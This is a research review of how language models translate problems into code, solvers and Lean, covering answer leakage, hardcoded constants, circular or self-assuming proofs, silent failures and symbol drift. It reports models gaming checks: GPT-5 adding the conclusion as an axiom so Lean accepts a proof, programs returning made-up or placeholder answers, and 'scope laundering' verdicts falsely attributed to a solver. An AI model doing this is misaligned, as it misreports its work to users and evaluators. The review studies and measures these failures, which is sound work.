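Amonkar and colleagues found little sign that solving the problem in the trace either helps the model write a better program or distracts it from the translation. A simple correlation would be misleading, because on hard problems models both solve in the trace more often and make more errors. To avoid this, they compared programs written for the same problem and used a statistical model to adjust for differences between models, datasets and languages.

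Accuracy was 0.7 points higher when models devoted ten more percentage points of the trace to solving (95% confidence interval −1.1 to +2.2), and 0.5 points higher when they spent 1,000 more tokens on it (−0.2 to +1.3). These intervals rule out a large average effect in either direction. BlocksWorld was the exception, with a gain of 4.7 points (0.4 to 8.3) for ten more percentage points of solving. That gain may be real, or it may be a chance result of analyzing four datasets separately.

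Programs that inherited something from the trace were also no less accurate on average than the others, although the interval runs from −9 to +7 points, so a sizable difference is possible. This is compatible with hardcoded programs doing poorly when the trace answer was wrong. Most trace answers are right, so a program that copies one usually passes, and the average hides the failures caused by copying wrong answers.

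One result hints that solving might be useful. Programs whose traces contained no solving were correct 9 percentage points less often than the rest. Most of that gap came from crashes, which affected 25% of the programs without solving and 12% of those with some. Among programs that ran, the gap shrank to 4 points and could be zero. The researchers say they can't rule out that working through an example helps a model write code that runs. But these comparisons are observational, and when the researchers reduced solving in experiments, using warnings or hidden values, accuracy did not fall.

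### Why Python draws more solving

The language of the program mattered more than the choice between Qwen and GPT-OSS-120B. On the same problems, solving took up a larger share of the traces that led to Python programs than of those that led to Z3 or PDDL programs. The difference was 20 percentage points on Meeting Planning, 16 on BlocksWorld, 6 on Calendar Scheduling and 3 on ZebraLogic. Only Qwen on ZebraLogic went against the trend.

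Amonkar and colleagues attribute this to how much of the search the model has to handle itself in each language. In Z3, a Meeting Planning program can state the travel times and the friends' availability, and the solver finds whom to visit and in what order. In Python, the model has to write a search over possible orders, which is much harder to get right, so it often starts trying out orders in the trace instead. Z3 saves the model less work on Calendar Scheduling, which needs only a loop over start times, and on ZebraLogic, where a Python program can run through permutations, much like the program for the seating puzzle.

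The pattern across datasets fits this account. In Python, solving took up 38% of the average trace on Meeting Planning and between 19% and 25% on the other datasets. In Z3, it took up 18% or 19% on every dataset. If harder problems led to more solving regardless of the language, Meeting Planning should have had a higher share in Z3 too.

The BlocksWorld comparison is less clean than the others because the PDDL prompt included a reference file with the starting position and goal already written in PDDL, whereas the Python prompt gave only the English description. Some of the 16-point gap may come from that extra help. Language explained more of the variation in solving than dataset or model did, but the three together explained only 27% of it.

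Switching from Python to Z3 also changed the kind of leakage. On Meeting Planning, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 hardcoded programs in Python and none in Z3, but the number of partly hardcoded programs rose from 11 to 14. Of its 100 Z3 programs, 25 produced no output, compared with 7 in Python. On the same task, 71 of Qwen's 100 Z3 programs produced no output, and many of its failed Z3 programs called functions that do not exist in Z3. A declarative language discourages a model from solving the problem before writing the program, but it only helps if the model can write in that language.

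### Mathematics programs with no working

Models wrote programs that skipped the working even before long reasoning traces became common. In their 2025 study of code-assisted mathematics, Al-Khalili and colleagues sorted Python programs from five models into six classes. They called a program "grounded" if it used recognizable mathematics to reach its answer.

| Class | How the program gets its answer | Grounded? |
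|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Calls a library function for the relevant mathematics, such as a greatest common divisor | Yes |
| Primitive | Uses basic arithmetic, because the problem needs nothing more | Yes |
| From scratch | Writes its own version of a library function | Yes |
| Brute force | Tries every possible value | No |
| Disorganized | Strings together steps that don't cohere | No |
| No logic | Returns a result without any steps that lead to it | No |

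Only the "no logic" class resembles hardcoding. In one example from the annotation guidelines, the program sets `x = 6`, with a comment that this is the lowest common multiple of 3 and 2, and returns `x`. Brute-force programs also count as ungrounded, even though they search for the answer, so the totals for ungrounded programs would greatly overstate how often models leaked an answer.

Two of the researchers labeled 300 programs by hand. They worked line by line because they had found that people often disagreed on a single label for a whole program. They used 210 of the programs to train a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of tests, and the rest to check it. The tree counted features such as function calls, loops and unused variables, without analyzing what the code meant. It still matched the human labels 81% of the time, compared with 73% for OpenAI's o3-mini acting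 as a judge. The language model did especially poorly on "no logic" programs, identifying only 37% of them. It tended to misclassify copying numbers from the question as work on the problem.

On ASDiv, a set of grade-school problems used here with the simplest removed, the decision tree classified 16% of StarCoder2's programs as having no logic. The true share may be higher, because in the check against human labels the tree found only 68% of the "no logic" programs, while 91% of those it put in that class belonged there. If the same rates held for StarCoder2 alone, about 21% of its programs would have had no logic. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 also had large ungrounded shares, 26% and 43%, but most of those programs were brute-force searches.

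Skipping the working did not seem to reduce accuracy. StarCoder2's "no logic" programs were right 61.5% of the time, and its conceptual programs 48% of the time. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 57.5% and 35.7%. Al-Khalili and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorized answers. But the models could equally have skipped the working on problems easy enough to do without it. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the two classes contain different problems.

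The study also found something like partly fixed programs. The researchers examined 20 programs from StarCoder2 and Llama 3.1 that the tree had classed as primitive, to find out why accuracy in that class was low. In eight, the model had worked out one step without code and written only the result into the program. The result was wrong, and the interpreter carried the error through the remaining steps.

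Three of the models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 and StarCoder2, were also tested on MATH500, a harder set that goes up to high-school competition problems. For all three, the number of conceptual programs fell by about half, while brute-force and "no logic" programs roughly doubled. Many of the "no logic" programs from StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5 just returned an answer. GPT-4o-mini often solved the problem in English in the comments and then returned the result, using the comments as a reasoning trace. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics*, the version published in July 2025, instead classifies programs by whether their logic is sound, and again reports fewer sound programs from every model as problems get harder.

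These models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other four from 2024, and none of them writes a long reasoning trace before its program. The 16% figure comes from a 15-billion-parameter coding model that few people would now choose for mathematics, so it is not a usable estimate for current systems. The shift on harder problems is more likely to hold for current systems, since the Meeting Planning and ZebraLogic results from 2026 also show models doing more of the work themselves as problems grow.

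### Newer models in related settings

More recent models can still write code that returns values it does not compute. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, published in September 2026, tested Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 992 problems from the Project Euler website, using a prompt that prohibited putting in known answers. Even so, 38.4% of the 7,593 methods the models wrote did not compute the value they returned.

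That rate is not comparable with the 9% for formalizers because the models were working through problems in bulk, under instructions not to check their code. The rate also ranged from 4.7% to 87.0% depending on the model, the coding tool and how the prompt organized the files. For GPT-5.4 mini, asking for a separate file per problem instead of one file per hundred reduced the rate from 87.0% to 41.8%. Only 5% of the 1,843 hardcoded constants matched the published solution, so most were not solved answers either. The match rate was 44.3% on the first hundred problems, whose answers are widely available online, and 0.1% from problem 401 onward, so the models apparently recalled the well-known answers and made up the rest.

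Another measure is how often a model's final answer appears in its code's output. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, studied mathematics models that alternate between writing text and running Python. They describe a common pattern in which the model finishes a derivation in text and then runs code only to confirm it. To counter this, they trained a small model, THINC-4B, to write a short plan and then do all further reasoning in code. Its final answer appeared somewhere in the code's output in 99.2% of its attempts, compared with 88.4% for ReTool and 74.3% for rStar2, two earlier systems.

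These percentages are upper limits on how much the models relied on their code, because they include answers that a model derived in text and then confirmed with Python. The remaining attempts are easier to interpret. In about a quarter of rStar2's attempts, the final answer never appeared in the interpreter's output.

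## When the translation assumes what it should prove

A proof checker such as Lean is stricter than a Python interpreter, which will run a program that only prints an answer. Lean rejects any proof with a gap in it. But every proof starts from axioms, and when the question is in ordinary English, the formalizer writes the axioms as well as the proof. Like any solver, Lean checks only that the conclusion follows from those axioms, not that the axioms match the question.

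Here is a toy problem, adapted from the prompts that Kim and colleagues gave their models. The cat is blue, and anything nice is red. Is the cat red? The right answer is "uncertain", since nothing in the premises makes the cat nice. This Lean file nevertheless proves that the cat is red:

```
axiom Thing : Type
axiom Cat : Thing
axiom Blue : Thing → Prop
axiom Nice : Thing → Prop
axiom Red : Thing → Prop
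axiom premise1 : Blue Cat
axiom premise2 : ∀ x : Thing, Nice x → Red x
axiom extra : Red Cat

theorem cat_is_red : Red Cat := extra
```

The first five lines set up the vocabulary, and the next two translate the premises correctly. The line named `extra` adds the conclusion as an axiom. The proof, which comes after `:=`, is a single word. If `extra` were `¬ Red Cat` instead, an equally short proof would show that the cat is not red.

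A mistranslated premise can have the same effect less visibly. If `premise2` were `Blue x → Red x`, the file would need no extra axiom, and the proof would be `premise2 Cat premise1`, which looks like a real deduction. Only someone who compared the file with the question would notice the mistranslation.

### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

Kim and colleagues, whose definition of formalization gaming appeared earlier, tested this in a study published in April 2026. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Of the problems, 203 came from FOLIO, where a statement can be true, false or uncertain, and 100 came from Multi-LogiEval, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions. In the simplest setup, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in one pass. If Lean rejected the code, the model received the error messages and could try again. The researchers ran every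 problem three times under each condition.

In the baseline condition, the model was free to choose its answer, and one of its worked examples ended in "uncertain". In the directed condition, the prompt specified which answer to prove but let the model report failure. The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation "may not be sufficient" and removed the example in which the model reports failure, which came close to inviting the model to cheat.

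The models' translations mostly did not assume what they should have proved. In the baseline condition, when the models answered true or false rather than uncertain, 94% to 98% of their answers matched the benchmark's label. When the models were told which answer to prove, the results on FOLIO were also what honest translation would produce. About 65% of the statements are not labeled true, and GPT-5 reported failure 66% of the time when told to prove that a statement was true. With the hint, the failure rate fell only to 62%.

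Kim and colleagues then looked at cases where a compiled proof came with a wrong definite answer. They had Claude Opus 4.5 compare 124 of these proofs with the original questions, and it judged 95 of the translations (77%) to be faithful. They concluded that there was no evidence of systematic gaming in one-pass generation.

The 77% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a valid proof from a faithful translation should not give a wrong answer. Something must have gone wrong in those 95 cases. The label could be wrong, the premises could contradict each other, the question could be ambiguous, the model could have reported an answer that its proof did not support, or Claude could have missed a mistranslation. Some of the labels and premises were certainly faulty. One FOLIO problem states that Beijing is in northern China and asks whether it is in southern China, and the benchmark gives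 the answer as "uncertain".

The hint may also have had some effect. In the baseline and directed conditions, 12 of the 75 errors rested on unfaithful translations, compared with 17 of 49 in the nudged condition. These numbers are small, and only two of the 29 unfaithful translations added the conclusion as an axiom. The most common fault, in 11 cases, was adding world knowledge that the premises did not state.

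### Proving a statement and its negation

The directed and nudged conditions also allowed a test that needs no judge. The researchers ran every problem twice, asking once for a proof that the statement was true and once for a proof that it was false. Consistent premises can support at most one of these proofs. If the model proves both, either it translated the question differently each time or the question contradicts itself.

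In the toy problem, a model that adds `Red Cat` when told to prove "true" and `¬ Red Cat` when told to prove "false" would fail this test, without anyone having to decide which translation was wrong.

Both proofs succeeded on 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and condition, and on 3 to 11 of the 100 Multi-LogiEval problems. Most of the FOLIO cases came from errors in the benchmark. One group of problems includes the contradictory premises that James works in the lab and that he doesn't, and a proof checker will accept a proof of anything from a contradiction. After the researchers removed the faulty problems, at most four FOLIO cases remained in any condition.

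Multi-LogiEval was harder to interpret. One problem asks, "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" If this means "if Alex got sunburnt, was it sunny?", the answer is yes. If it means "did Alex get sunburnt, and was it sunny?", the answer is no, because the premises imply that Alex was not sunburnt. A model can legitimately prove either answer, depending on which reading it translates. Across the two benchmarks, Kim and colleagues attributed 27 of the remaining wrong-way proofs to unfaithful translation and 33 to ambiguous questions or flipped negations, both of which they treated as quirks of the dataset.

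The test detects only inconsistency. A model will pass if it misreads a premise the same way both times, or if it distorts the translation to reach "true" but gives up on reaching "false".

### Locking the translation before the proof

An obvious remedy is to finish the translation before the proof begins. Kim and colleagues tried this with a two-stage pipeline. In the first stage, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. In the second stage, the same model was given this file and the original question and had to replace the placeholder with a proof. The prompt told it not to change the axioms or the theorem. The model could still change them because it returned the whole file, and the researchers used a script to find out what it had changed.

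GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 runs. Kim and colleagues analyzed 105 of these, leaving out two with faulty problems. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 17 added world knowledge, 13 added an invention with no basis in the question, and 12 added something that contradicted the existing axioms. Claude judged only two of the 105 files faithful.

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. The 105 cases came from 88 problems, and on 73 of those it added an axiom in some runs but not others. On those 73 problems, runs with an added axiom took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for runs without one.

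DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked axioms only twice. Its errors were in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises. Comparing the two stages could not reveal these errors because the model kept the same mistranslations in the second stage. A stricter pipeline could have blocked GPT-5's additions by taking only the proof from the second stage and inserting it into the locked file, but this would not have prevented DeepSeek-R1's errors.

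Locking also lowered accuracy on FOLIO, from 85% to 70% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 76% for DeepSeek-R1. When the right answer was "uncertain", GPT-5 gave a definite answer 90 times in 207 runs, compared with 13 times in the one-pass baseline. For DeepSeek-R1, the number rose from 12 to 55.

The design may have caused some of this. The first stage had to translate without considering how a proof might go, and the second stage could not send a bad translation back for repair. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may have pushed models toward unfaithful fixes. The result is good evidence that separating the two steps is not enough, but GPT-5's 107 cases do not establish the rate to expect from other pipelines.

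### Case 177

The medal problem mentioned earlier, number 177 in the study, shows how differently the two models handled the same gap, between winning the most medals in Tokyo and winning the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 kept the place and the event apart:

```
axiom P3 : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
theorem goal : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics := sorry
```

Nothing connects the two lines. Instead of adding the general rule that would link them, GPT-5 added the goal as an axiom, and Lean accepted the proof. DeepSeek-R1 had removed the gap during translation:

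```
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic := sorry
```

Here the premise and the goal are identical, so the proof is just `usMedals`.

Despite its proof, GPT-5 then answered "uncertain", on the grounds that the axiom it had added was not legitimate. DeepSeek-R1 answered "true", which is the benchmark's label. A scorer that checks only the final answer therefore marks GPT-5 wrong, although it translated the premise faithfully and reported the gap, and marks DeepSeek-R1 right for a proof that assumes its conclusion.

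Claude, the judge, caught GPT-5's added axiom but missed DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation. It also missed a mistranslation in the one-pass baseline, where a conclusion about "a design by Max" became a statement about designs that Max adores. When the researchers checked 50 of Claude's verdicts by hand, they found six missed errors and some false alarms. The finding of no systematic gaming is therefore limited to what Claude and the both-directions test could detect.

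Other researchers have found that automatic checks accept too many translations. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), an automated check passed 74% of the statements that Lean had proved, but a manual audit found only about 43% of them faithful to the problem. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, report that a leading translation model with a published accuracy of 97% scored 67% when a Lean expert checked its translations.

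### What a contract leaves unsaid

Case 177 is awkward partly because most people would accept the inference. They wouldn't ask for a rule connecting places to events when told that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. Contracts also often rely on unstated premises, and *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) examines what happens when a formalizer has to supply them.

Wang and colleagues started from ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from a contract with a hypothesis about it, and the task is to say whether the passage entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The original labels reflect how a person would interpret the contract. They relabeled 400 examples by a strict logical standard, under which a passage P entails a hypothesis H only if P and not-H cannot both be true,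 contradicts H only if P and H cannot both be true, and is otherwise neutral.

Under this standard, 71 examples changed from entailment to neutral, and only 14 changed the other way. In one neutral example, the passage lets the recipient use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. In another, the passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and the hypothesis is that confidential information may include things said aloud. Wang and colleagues label this neutral too, because the passage doesn't state that speaking is a way of disclosing information.

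The second ruling is hard to accept as a model for legal work. Both additions would turn "neutral" into "entailment", but only the one about speech is defensible. A formalizer would have good reason to add that speaking is a way of disclosing information, whatever the hypothesis was, because that is part of what the words mean. The purpose of the disclosure, however, is a fact about one particular agreement, and the formalizer should look it up in the rest of the document instead of assuming it.

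Even trained annotators found it difficult to distinguish entailment from neutral. Two of them agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about this distinction.

Wang and colleagues tested five models with four methods, on a set that they had expanded to 610 examples. Two of the methods asked the model for a direct answer. The "simple" version gave it the annotators' guidelines, and the "structured" version used the longer prompt written for formal reasoning. In the other two methods, the model translated the passage and the hypothesis into logic. In one, the model then predicted the verdict of the solver, Z3, and in the other, the researchers ran Z3.

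| Model | Direct, simple | Direct, structured | Model states the verdict | Z3 gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "neutral" would score 48%. Every model scored higher when it produced the verdict itself than when Z3 produced it. The researchers describe three ways the formal methods failed.

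The researchers call the most common failure "scope laundering". The model reports a verdict such as "entailment" as if it came from the solver, but the solver returns "neutral" when they run the program. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% if programs that would not run are left out). Unlike in translation leakage, the answer never enters the program, and an evaluator can rule out scope laundering by running the solver.

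The reverse, "implicit constraint blindness", was rare. In these cases, the solver correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model missed, even though the formulas contained everything needed to derive it. The rate ranged from 0.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 4.4% for Claude.

The remaining failure was in writing the Z3 code. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, while all of Claude's were usable. The unusable programs counted as errors, so much of the solver's apparent disadvantage comes from broken code rather than from logic. For DeepSeek, the solver's accuracy is 45% across all programs but works out to about 59% across the usable ones.

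Wang and colleagues argue that the models score higher than the solver because they rely on assumptions that the contract does not support. It is more likely that many of the formal programs were faulty and the model did better when it ignored its own program. Unsupported assumptions do explain the errors in direct answering well, since with the simple prompt, between 12% and 30% of all examples were neutral ones that the model called entailment. But the labels are strict, so such assumptions should lower a model's score, which makes them a weaker explanation for the models' lead over the solver.

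Some of the programs also contained unsupported assumptions. In one example, the passage requires either party to return all materials on request, and the hypothesis is that the recipient may keep some information afterwards. The formalizer added axioms about permissions and about obligations that survive the agreement, none of which were in the passage. It was prompted to include relevant legal assumptions and had access to the hypothesis when it chose them, so it could pick assumptions that suit a conclusion. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

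Under the proposed remedy, the solver would start from the contract's literal terms and find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict. A lawyer would then accept or reject each one. This wouldn't settle which assumptions are fair, but it would make them explicit.

### Theorems that already contain the answer

People who formalize math problems have been writing the answers into the formal statements for years, mostly for practical reasons. Lean checks proofs of definite claims, and "find the smallest possible value" is not a claim. The usual solution is to look up the answer, write it into the statement, and ask for a proof that it is correct.

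Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, illustrate this with a 2026 problem from the AIME, an American high-school competition. The problem asks for the smallest possible length of one side of a triangle. If `Property` is the set of lengths that satisfy the conditions, there are two ways to state the task:

```
theorem original : ∃ answer : ℕ, IsLeast Property answer
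theorem reduced : IsLeast Property 245
```

Most Lean benchmarks contain a reduced version of the competition problem, in which the theorem already states the answer a contestant would have to find. Using this version is legitimate if the claim is only that a system can prove things, but it is misleading to report that the system solved the competition problem.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, measured how much difference this makes. They call the reduced version "Easy Mode" and the version with the answer left blank "Hard Mode". They had Lean experts rewrite two benchmarks in Hard Mode, miniF2F (school mathematics and competition problems) and FIMO (drawn from problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad). They also used PutnamBench, from a university-level competition, and CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. A specialist model, Goedel-Prover-V2,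 wrote the proofs, with 32 attempts per problem. In one setup, the general reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B first found the answer and wrote it into the theorem.

| Benchmark (problems) | Answer given | Prover must find it | GPT-OSS-120B finds it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (244) | 215 | 57 | 201 |
| PutnamBench (660) | 43 | 23 | 36 |
| CombiBench (100) | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| FIMO (149) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

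The fall from 215 to 57 on miniF2F understates the effect, because some of the problems are ordinary proofs with no answer to hide. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 33 of those in the last setup. If it solved about as many when it had to find the answers itself, only about 24 of the 57 solved problems had a hidden answer, compared with 168 when GPT-OSS-120B found the answers.

But the fall doesn't show that finding the answers is hard. GPT-OSS-120B found all of them on miniF2F, though it may have seen some in training, since the problems are public. Liu and colleagues attribute the prover's poor results to its training, which did not include Hard Mode problems. On PutnamBench, GPT-OSS-120B found 86% of the answers, but the prover still proved only 36 theorems. Supplying the answer therefore helps a specialist prover a great deal when it works alone, but much less when it is paired with a strong reasoning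 model.

Leaving the answer blank creates a different loophole. In the AIME problem, a model can fill the blank with `sInf Property`, so that the statement says only that the smallest possible value is the smallest possible value. Lean accepts the proof because the statement is true. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 346 PutnamBench problems with blank answers, it produced 8 genuine solutions and 134 that compiled but had unacceptable answers, many of them circular. To prevent this, they list the symbols permitted in each problem's answer, and for the AIME problem they allow only a plain number.

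Language models that translate problems into Lean have the same difficulty, since they usually don't have the answer. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes three options, each with a drawback. The translator can write an answer into the theorem, but it needs the answer to do so. It can define the answer as a placeholder, but then the prover has to edit the file. Or it can state only that an answer exists, but this allows circular proofs.

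Hirtz and colleagues tested translation on 300 competition problems, nearly all of them questions. A model translating in one step wrote a guessed answer into 70.9% of its theorems, even with corrective feedback. When they split the translation into four stages and told the model not to guess, the rate fell to 2.7%. Many of the guesses were wrong, so those theorems could not be proved. Yet the one-step translator scored higher on the standard measure of translation quality, 55.3% to 50.3%. The language model that judged the translations for this measure tended to reject theorems that stated only that an answer exists.

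Benchmark builders are gradually separating finding an answer from proving it. In *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 statements from research mathematics, the answer to a "find" question has its own placeholder, which the solver must fill before proving the theorem. *CombiBench* (2025) also leaves blanks, forbids new axioms and requires the answer to match the reference. But researchers do not always test models this way. The evaluation in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) used CombiBench with the answers filled in, and the model solved 12 of 77 problems. *VERITAS* (2026) left out the fill-in problems and reports solving 17 of 55. Neither score measures the ability to find answers, and the two are not comparable. On PutnamBench's public leaderboard, Sun and colleagues counted 33 entries with the answers supplied and two without.

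A statement that leaves the answer blank can still mistranslate the rest of the problem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) lists statements in that benchmark that are easier than the original problems, some because the translator added a helpful assumption. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, detect some faulty statements with a test related to the both-directions test. If a problem has one right answer but Lean accepts proofs of two, the statement must be wrong. For example, one problem asked how many children can share 12 candies if each gets four. The translation required only that the answer divide 12, so both 3 and 6 were provable. The test flagged 1.8% of the statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 6.1% of those from smaller open-weight translators. These are minimum error rates, because a wrong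 statement can still have only one provable answer.

Human review doesn't remove every error either. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that did not match their sources, although only three made the problem easier. An extra assumption can also be harmless. The collection's version of Erdős Problem 124 originally included one by mistake, but the AI system Aristotle proved the theorem without using it.

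## Answers lost in translation and execution

A bad translation can also make a system miss an answer it should have found. Sometimes the failure is obvious because the program crashes, runs out of time or reports that no solution exists. In other cases the program runs without any sign of error, but the solver has correctly solved a different problem.

### Loud and silent failures

The right seating for Ann, Bob and Cy is Ann 1, Bob 3, Cy 2. Three small slips in the Z3 program have very different effects on that answer:

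| Slip | What comes back | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| A closing bracket is missing | An error message | Yes |
| The program has an extra clue, `Bob != 3` | No solution | Yes, if the puzzle must have a solution |
| The clue `Bob != 2` is missing | Ann 1, Bob 3, Cy 2 or Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3 | None |

In the last case, the second seating puts Bob in the one chair the puzzle rules out for him. That seating still satisfies every line of the program, so Z3 may return it.

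More generally, let R be the set of answers that satisfy the question and P the set that satisfy the program. If P is empty, the solver reports that there is no solution. If everything in P is also in R, any answer the solver returns is valid, although the program may have excluded the best one. If P contains something outside R, the solver may return a wrong answer. When the program for the seating puzzle omits Bob's clue, R contains one seating and P contains two. The solver works only with P, so it produces no error message to send back to the model.

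Checking for a second solution would catch this error, because the puzzle is meant to have exactly one. It wouldn't help with a timetabling problem that has hundreds of valid solutions, or with a wrong program that happens to have a single solution.

Models sometimes write programs that return a placeholder answer instead of reporting failure. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, the May 2026 study of solver programs, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program for packing squares into a larger square. On big inputs, or when its search ran too long, the program returned a layout with every square in the same corner. DeepSeek-V3.2's program for a chess puzzle fell back on listing the squares row by row, with a comment that it would "hope for the best". Both outputs have the right format, so they look like answers. Models also kept adding their own time limits and handing hard cases from the solver to a homemade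 search, so the researchers had to forbid both in their prompts.

### How often programs run

Early formalizers often wrote programs that did not run. In 2023, Pan and colleagues reported that 79.9% of GPT-4's programs for FOLIO ran, but only 32.6% of those for AR-LSAT, a set of analytical questions from the American law school admission test. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, found that 84% of GPT-4o's FOLIO programs ran when written for the theorem prover Prover9, but only 40% when written for Z3. They also reran an earlier Z3 experiment with GPT-3.5, and the share of programs that ran fell from 99% to 20% because the model had started leaving out a closing bracket.

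Newer models write much cleaner code, at least in some languages. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sorted their failures by whether the program ran. These are the results for first attempts, before any repair:

| Type of program | Programs that ran | Wrong programs that ran anyway |
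|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | 97% | 957 of 1,088 (88%) |
| Constraint models | 61% | 86 of 220 (39%) |
| Planning files | 100% | 187 of 187 (100%) |

Overall, 82% of the wrong programs ran without an error. Excluding the 116 planning failures caused by faulty benchmark questions lowers the figure only to 81%. The overall figure mostly reflects logical formulas, which made up most of the sample, so the separate rows are a better guide. Wrong constraint models, by contrast, raised an error more often than they ran without one.

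The table probably understates silent mistranslation. For logic and constraint problems, the scorer checked only the final answer, so a program that encoded the wrong problem but reached the right answer counted as correct.

### What silent failures get wrong

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong in programs that run. The researchers took 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling, packing and route planning, and asked three models to write one reusable program per problem. They ran each program on multiple versions of its problem, 2,565 versions in all, with a limit of 256 seconds per run. A separate checker tested every answer.

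Each model wrote programs in three styles, which were plain Python, Python that called Google's OR-Tools solver, and MiniZinc, a dedicated modeling language, run with the same solver. The last two styles are declarative. Each cell below gives the share of versions for which the program returned an answer, followed by the share for which the answer was correct.

| Model | Plain Python | Python with OR-Tools | MiniZinc with OR-Tools |
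|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78% / 63% | 79% / 70% | 57% / 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% / 61% | 82% / 72% | 59% / 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% / 29% | 52% / 44% | 34% / 30% |

The gap between the two numbers in a cell is the silent failure rate. It is largest for plain Python and smallest for MiniZinc, which rejects badly formed models before they reach the solver. But MiniZinc programs returned far fewer answers, so they solved fewer problems overall. In every style, most missing answers were timeouts.

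OR-Tools programs produced 837 answers that broke the problem's own rules. To find the causes, the researchers examined the code behind 750 of them, from the twelve problems where such answers were most common, and traced all 750 to mistranslations.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping constraints in a long description | 38% | One or two of a problem's four to ten rules never reach the program |
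| Using a different output convention from the checker | 36% | In a kidney exchange, the program marks an unmatched participant by pairing them with themselves, and the checker rejects this |
| Recalling a familiar problem type | 16% | The program makes a traveling purchaser visit every city, although the question allows skipping some |
| Misreading special values in the data | 10% | The program reads a fuel cost of 0 as "no road" instead of "free" |

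These percentages are less precise than they look. One program handles every version of a problem, so the 750 wrong answers came from only about two dozen programs. A single mistake could produce dozens of wrong answers.

The models are plainly at fault when they skip a stated rule, but less clearly so when they get output conventions or special values wrong, because the problem descriptions rarely spelled these out. Such mistakes account for 46% of the failures. In the kidney exchange problem, all three models marked an unmatched participant the same way, and the checker rejected all of their answers. Some of those answers may have been wrong only in their notation, which would make them lost answers in the fullest sense. All three models also failed on the same five problems, which also suggests the descriptions were partly to blame.

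Plain Python programs contained the same translation mistakes and also faulty searches. The researchers compared the problems that failed in both styles and estimated that faulty searches caused about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, 51% of DeepSeek's and 29% of Gemini's.

### Two words, two symbols

A translation can include every sentence of the question and still fail because it uses two names for one thing. Suppose a question states that every student has a library card and that Mia is a pupil. The model might write:

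```
all x (Student(x) -> HasCard(x))
Pupil(Mia)
```

Most readers would conclude that Mia has a card. The solver treats `Student` and `Pupil` as unrelated symbols, so it never applies the rule to Mia and returns "uncertain". *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this symbol drift.

Existing benchmarks mostly hide the problem by repeating the same word for the same idea. Li and colleagues built a benchmark called SoLT by rewording five existing datasets with synonyms, paraphrases and changes of sentence structure. They filtered out rewordings that strayed too far in meaning, and people who answered the original and reworded questions got at least 94% right on both. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply:

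| Dataset (solver) | Original | Reworded | Reworded, with a symbol table |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (Prover9) | 73.8% | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| ProverQA (Prover9) | 86.8% | 58.2% | 76.7% |
| PrOntoQA (Pyke) | 90.5% | 46.4% | 87.1% |
| Ordering puzzles (python-constraint) | 96.0% | 72.0% | 82.8% |
| ProofWriter (Prover9) | 95.5% | 65.4% | 91.8% |
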